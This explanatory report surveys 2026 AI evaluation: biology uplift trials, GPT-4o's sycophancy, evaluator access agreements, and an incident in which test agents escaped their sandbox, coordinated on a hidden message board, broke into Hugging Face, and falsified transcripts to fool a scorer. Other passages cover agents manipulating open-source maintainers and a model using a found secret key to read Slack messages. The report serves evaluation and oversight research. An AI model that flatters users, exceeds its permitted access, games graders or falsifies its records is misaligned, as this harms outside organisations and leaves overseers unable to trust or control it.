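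After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even slightly lowered the success rate, but it probably didn't triple it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports "some confidence there was not a large effect".

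The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the AI developers, paid for the trial with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Developers could benefit from a finding that their models don't help much with dangerous work. But the funders had no authority over the design, and blinded assessment and a preregistered measure leave little room to steer the result.

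### What the trial could have missed

The tasks were much harder than expected. The table compares the result with the assumptions Hong and colleagues used to choose the trial's size, and with the predictions of biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting).

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
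| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference if the planning assumptions had been right, but so few people finished that the chance was much lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. It would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of successful novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that size, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

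Researchers can also learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one gets. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead can carry through to the end. Still, the result suggests that models helped people get started, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

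The estimate of 1.4 is far below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found on the computer tasks. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because one measures correct answers and the other completed experiments. But anyone who had used the computer results to predict the laboratory results would have expected AI to help much more than the trial found.

### Why the models helped less in the laboratory

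One likely reason is that laboratory work takes practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the lab.

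Lack of practice can't explain everything, though. Cell culture relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task.

Bad advice was also a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the trial. One core task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with access to models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt.

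Twelve people completed that task. The success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, based on the 29 people who were in a position to succeed. It would have been 21% if 56 had been. The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. But at least part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was a planning mistake, and models had often given the wrong advice.

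This is surprising, because models did very well on written questions about planning experiments. The difference may be that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the information needed to answer them. Novices may leave out something important, and they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models on their own often scored higher than novices using them. More use doesn't seem to be enough to fix this, since the heaviest users in the trial were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

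Written questions also leave out most of the laboratory work. A VCT score can accurately measure troubleshooting knowledge and still have poor construct validity as a measure of how much a model helps a beginner over eight weeks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a newer benchmark for planning experiments, comes with a warning that it does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results.

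Some benchmarks now use material from everyday research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous ordinary results are. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents a laboratory's real records and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are rough because the benchmark has only 20 tasks and each agent attempted them once. These tests come closer to testing the judgement that research requires, but they still test the model without a novice.

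### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

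CB-1 covers how much a model helps novices. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, partly because its own small trials had found that the model helped novices with plans to acquire biological weapons. Active Site's trial later included Opus 4. The trial doesn't show that those safeguards were unnecessary, because it left out the acquisition of materials and couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. To wait for a clear laboratory result, a developer would also have had to release the model first or delay it for many months.

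Anthropic was still running trials on paper with newer models in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's VCT score as 57.4%, compared with 22.1% for experts. Yet in a separate trial, which involved no laboratory work, nobody who used the model to write a virology plan produced a complete one. Their plans had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

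The average with the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, better than with Opus 4.6. The difference could easily be due to who took part, a common problem in small trials.

### Expert teams and the CB-2 decision

Trials with novices can't show whether a model could replace a rare expert, so for CB-2 Anthropic tests what specialists can do with the model's help. For Mythos 5.2, it used two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements. In each, 16 participants had 16 hours to write reports. Graders scored the reports and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

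Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that reports written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is about two working days, Mythos 5.2 would have made the work roughly seven times as fast. But no report written with any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

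Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at literature review and computational analysis but had poor judgement. It cited papers that were only loosely relevant, overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered. These errors and the low feasibility scores supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached CB-2. That conclusion is reasonable, because a model can save an expert time without being able to replace the expert, and getting a plan quickly is of limited use if the plan probably won't work.

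The estimate of time saved is weaker evidence than it looks, because no comparison group worked without the model. Of the 32 participants, 27 told Anthropic that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it, but people are poor judges of this. In Active Site's trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Feasibility scores also depend on the graders' judgement. Some of the participants' problems came from the software around the model, and they might have produced better plans with better tools or more time.

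Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. He isn't convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that does cross the threshold. His criticism seems right. If Anthropic decided in advance what feasibility score would trigger stronger safeguards, or at least an outside review, outsiders could check its decision, and a worrying result would be harder to explain away.

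The judgement affects who can use the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to the older Claude Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits. The restrictions also hinder legitimate scientists. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did.

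### Fast tests and slow trials

A laboratory trial takes too long for a developer to use it in deciding whether to release a particular model. A developer can run a written benchmark on a new model within hours, but Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still at work, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had replaced the Claude models they tested.

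Cost is less of an obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench is older than Reilly and colleagues' similarly named benchmark and was made by different people. But developers can run a finished benchmark on every new model for very little money, while each new trial needs new participants and months of laboratory time. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials or that government institutes could run them.

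Occasional trials would be most useful for checking the faster tests. Researchers could also run several benchmarks on the participants' models and give the participants a short planning exercise, then see which results best predicted success in the laboratory. One trial covers too few models to establish such a link, but repeated trials with the same tasks could, and they could also show how quickly the benefit to novices is growing.

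No hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by the end of November 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and that they handled poorly written questions much better than the older models did. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

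## Test results against incidents: GPT-4o's flattery and the Hugging Face break-in

Active Site's trial was designed to check whether written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. Evaluators can also check tests after an incident, by going back to the model's earlier results and asking why they didn't reveal the problem.

Testing may fail to prevent an incident for four main reasons. Perhaps nobody tested for the fault, or the test cases were unlike the situations where it appeared. The model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. Or the test results may have been accurate, but the safeguards around the model failed. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, a new test won't help much if the problem was that nobody had switched on the monitoring.

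### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

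OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users.

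Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update on the strength of good test results, despite a vague unease about it. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

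The A/B test partly measured what OpenAI had just trained the model to increase, a flaw that more users wouldn't have fixed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the results OpenAI looked at in the test. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A good test result was therefore weak evidence that the model had become more helpful.

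OpenAI mostly blames gaps in its tests, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. A sycophancy test would probably have helped, since it could have turned a vague impression into a number that was hard to ignore. Still, Willison has a point, because the staff had noticed something, and a developer that acts only on faults it has a benchmark for will miss new kinds of fault.

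OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its deception results to track progress. For some updates, it planned an extra trial before release in which volunteers would give feedback.

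### Checking the new test against real use

A few months later, OpenAI could compare its offline sycophancy score with behavior in real conversations. The GPT-5 system card reports that the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

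The fixed prompts had therefore predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size. This agreement is more reassuring than the offline score alone, because OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model trained that way might learn to score well on familiar kinds of prompts without becoming less sycophantic elsewhere. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a similar grader scored those conversations, a model that had learned to get good scores from it would look better on both measures.

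The percentages leave out how common the problem was, and the comparison is with a later GPT-4o, not with the version that OpenAI withdrew.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack that retrieves a hidden flag. OpenAI was testing what its models could do so that it could choose safeguards for release, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

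OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events. By 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a shared message board and reached the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days, the agents broke into its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. The next day, OpenAI connected them to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public.

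GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents had also used a message board during training in May. Later that month, one OpenAI team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

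### What the earlier tests had implied

According to Epoch AI, the agents' hacking ability should not have been a surprise. Several independent benchmarks, including ExploitGym itself and UK AISI's simulated networks, had already suggested that the best models could carry out this kind of attack if their safeguards were off, though the exact details would have been hard to predict.

OpenAI had drawn a milder conclusion about the models it was releasing, writing in the GPT-5.6 system card that its testing suggested they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That may have been true of a single agent, but testing one agent at a time doesn't represent what happened in July, when hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. The card also didn't cover the research model that did most of the damage.

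None of these tests measured whether a model would attack another organisation without being asked, and OpenAI built one that did only after the incident. That is the main reason there was no warning of how the agents would behave. The closest thing to a warning was METR's finding in June that Sol cheated unusually often, but a model that exploits a bug in its own test environment won't necessarily break into someone else's computers.

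ExploitGym also included impossible tasks, a problem that made scores too low in SWE-bench. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. Some were probably just very hard, but others were impossible because the flaw they involve can't be used for an attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The impossible tasks gave very persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

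This gives evaluators a safety reason, as well as a statistical one, to check their tasks. They can also give agents an acceptable way to stop. In training, OpenAI now rewards its models for saying when a task seems broken, asking for clarification or giving up.

### What the agents were trying to do

In an early account in late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass, and that they might not have thought of this as cheating.

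In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

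Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, which was impossible in many of their tasks. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to Wijk and colleagues to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

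The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so many agents already had a passing answer, and nothing they did at Hugging Face could have improved their scores.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which still calls the attempt to look up solutions online a primary driver. The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader, but they suggest different precautions. Hiding the answers better can help if agents are only looking for the answers, but it would have done little in July, when the agents already had the flags. Evaluators also have to consider what agents believe about the scoring, even when those beliefs are false.

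The records also count against Fortune's suggestion that the agents didn't see anything wrong. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Others refused to take part.

Evaluators usually treat transcripts as a reliable record of what a model did, but this case is some reason for caution. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made at least one command look like a different one. These falsifications were all small, but a separate record of what the computers did would guard against larger ones.

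The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes, and their data left out some of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. The investigators didn't look into the earlier behaviour in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigations should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

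### The model or its safeguards?

OpenAI blames both. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the model had increasingly searched for hidden files, probed its surroundings and communicated with other agents without permission. Training had then reinforced some of this behaviour.

OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions have, including standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. In a test OpenAI built later, the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the July evaluation's conditions made misconduct much more likely than in ordinary use. But the model still had the tendency, and capability tests often require evaluators to remove safeguards.

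OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is weaker than its first, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour, then tested the monitor on the same incident. A different incident would be a fairer test.

The missing safeguards largely explain how the agents got as far as they did, but not why OpenAI hadn't known that its models would try.

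### Searching for other cases

After an incident, evaluators can search old test data for problems they hadn't known to look for. Anthropic did this with transcripts of its past evaluations after the break-in. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that the company had found three cases, going back to April, in which its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Reuters reported a fourth in September.

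Calculating a failure rate requires dividing the four cases by the number of runs searched, preferably counting only runs in which the model could have reached the internet, since it had no opportunity in the others. A search can also miss cases, as the later discovery of the fourth suggests.

Two outside evaluators also had incidents. Irregular, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity testers, told models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them (OpenAI, 2026). The fictional target in one challenge happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

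UK AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Information Security Buzz, agents tried to manipulate software maintainers and get malicious code into an open-source project. None of the attempts succeeded, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

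Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4% to 15%), but the seven models behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. Sol's two actions occurred in one or two runs, which leaves eight or nine for Mythos 5. If the runs were split equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about half of its runs.

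The table compares the conditions in three of the evaluations and gives the most likely reason that each one went wrong.

| Evaluator | Internet access | Limits on the agents | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off, but agents found a way around this | Agents were meant to stay isolated, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task | No earlier test of this tendency, and safeguards not applied |
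| Irregular | Meant to be off, but on by mistake | Agents were told they had no internet | A faulty set-up more than a fault in the model |
| UK AISI | On deliberately | Agents knew which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet | Unclear limits and reduced safeguards, as well as the model's own tendency |

The UK AISI case is the hardest to assign. The institute listed the missing instruction as a possible cause, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". But the agents knew the boundaries of the simulated network, and the institute considered their actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and weren't needed for the task.

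A later experiment helps separate the two causes. UK AISI built a simulated test based on recent incidents and ran it on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they clearly ruled it out. UK AISI's later figure for Astra, 29.2%, is much higher, so the rate probably depends on other details of the test too. Unclear limits evidently matter a great deal, but they don't explain all of the behaviour, since Astra often exceeded limits it had recognised.

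None of these cases clearly shows a model that behaved well because it recognised a test and then misbehaved in use. Some models may instead have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. If they believed this, they might have behaved better had they known the targets were real, though they might also have gone ahead anyway.

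### Turning the incident into a test

OpenAI built the ExploitGym HoneyPot test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Getting this flag takes about as much effort as one of the easier tasks, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident. The agent passes if it leaves that system alone, however many times it has failed at the assigned task.

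At the highest reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of runs. (OpenAI's figure of 48% in its launch announcement may come from a different setting.) Astra never mounted such an attack. Success at the tasks doesn't explain this, since Astra solved them honestly only 1.3% of the time.

In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within its permitted limits 99.93% of the time without the safety instructions that customers' versions have, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits every time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

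GPT-5.6 Cyber violated the limits a tenth as often as Sol, a model of the same generation. Cyber may have had better training for this kind of work, or OpenAI may have tested it on a different mix of tasks or at a lower reasoning effort. Until the reason is clear, it's safer to compare the Cyber models only with each other.

GPT-6 Cyber also outscored its predecessor on the ordinary ExploitGym benchmark, 48.5% to 32.1%. A model that solves more tasks honestly has less reason to cheat, so if the HoneyPot runs included tasks that the new model could solve, some of the improvement could come from greater skill. A harder set of tasks might then bring the violations back.

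A test that developers know about can also stop measuring the fault it was built to detect. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid planted flags without making it any more careful about other people's computers. OpenAI says that when it trained Astra, it didn't build tasks to target HoneyPot or reproduce the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it wanted to see whether that training would carry over to HoneyPot. If OpenAI's account is right, Astra's result is better evidence than a score on a test it had practised for. HoneyPot results will become weaker evidence with each new model, as descriptions of the test spread and developers learn what improves the score.

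Models might also work out what the test is for. OpenAI found that both Sol and Astra often reasoned about how it would grade or monitor them on HoneyPot. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol's also covered how OpenAI had set up the trap, yet Sol attacked more than half the time. OpenAI says evaluators can treat a test that prompts this kind of reasoning much like one whose answers have leaked into the training data.

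The best way to check whether the fault is gone is to look for it in other settings. For sycophancy, OpenAI could compare its offline score with millions of ordinary conversations. Break-ins are too rare for this, so evaluators have to rely on other tests and on milder forms of the same behaviour.

Some of those results support the HoneyPot score. In another OpenAI test, a simulated message board contained instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. On the HoneyPot tasks, 43% of a sample of Sol's transcripts included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra.

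UK AISI's test suggests the opposite. It also gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack a target outside them, and Astra attacked it in 12% of the runs whose instructions didn't mention the internet. HoneyPot covers only two planted systems, so a perfect score on it is limited evidence about other tasks.

Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials in OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' coding work, although it received fewer flags for misbehaviour overall. Searching for credentials was one of the steps that got the July agents into Hugging Face. In one case, an employee had asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

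## Outside evaluators inside the companies: the agreements of 2026

METR's investigators spent six days inside OpenAI, but only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies without waiting for an incident. These evaluators can see records of training and internal use that outsiders had rarely seen. The companies still choose the evaluators and keep varying amounts of control over what they can see and publish.

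### Short tests of a nearly finished model

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model to American and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

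These arrangements were informal for a long time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it had piloted tests with several companies but had no formal agreements or commitments on access. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, the centre said it would have to test the final version of GPT-4 and fine-tune the model itself before it could reliably judge the risks.

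Evaluators often had little time, too. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had little time to evaluate o3 and o4-mini. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more elicitation effort.

Some evaluators also began to review developers' own evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to mislead it.

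### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, so it did not have to fit its work around a model release.

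Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited chain of thought. The companies also supplied private information about what the model could do, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly their progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

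The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the results of those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

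Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not tell readers when it removed other interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit and rarely contested redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

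Readers probably lost little when METR left out weakly supported claims, as careful researchers often do. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because METR had seen private data from four competitors and a regulator would want to know which was worst at monitoring its agents. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

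### The dispute over publication

Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give the public more information. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitored its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms: the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building.

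OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

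Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text.

That distinction matters less if a contract defines confidential information broadly. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing such information without the developer's consent. If most of an evaluator's evidence is confidential, the developer can leave the conclusions unchanged but withhold the evidence readers need to check them.

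### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would do, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits on their access. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The table combines these accounts with the parts of the agreements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

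| Developer and evaluator | Team and task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, who can assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
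| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's; details still under discussion in October | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and test results; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
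| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| OpenAI and METR | Search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring also planned | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
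| OpenAI and Transluce | Search for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the top tier, with access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic said that after the current review, it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

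Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team works separately from METR's other researchers, including those on other projects with Anthropic. One of those projects was METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the study had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

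METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest to compare because the evaluator is the same. At Anthropic, METR can look into practices across the company. At OpenAI, it chooses what to investigate within a single run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. A thorough study of one large run could still find serious faults that OpenAI missed, but a good result would reveal little about other runs or how the company handles problems.

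Apollo has the most clearly defined task, which is to assess four claims: that training did not reward attempts to undermine human control, that demanding tests do not elicit such attempts, that models have not made them during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, training-run records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question model checkpoints.

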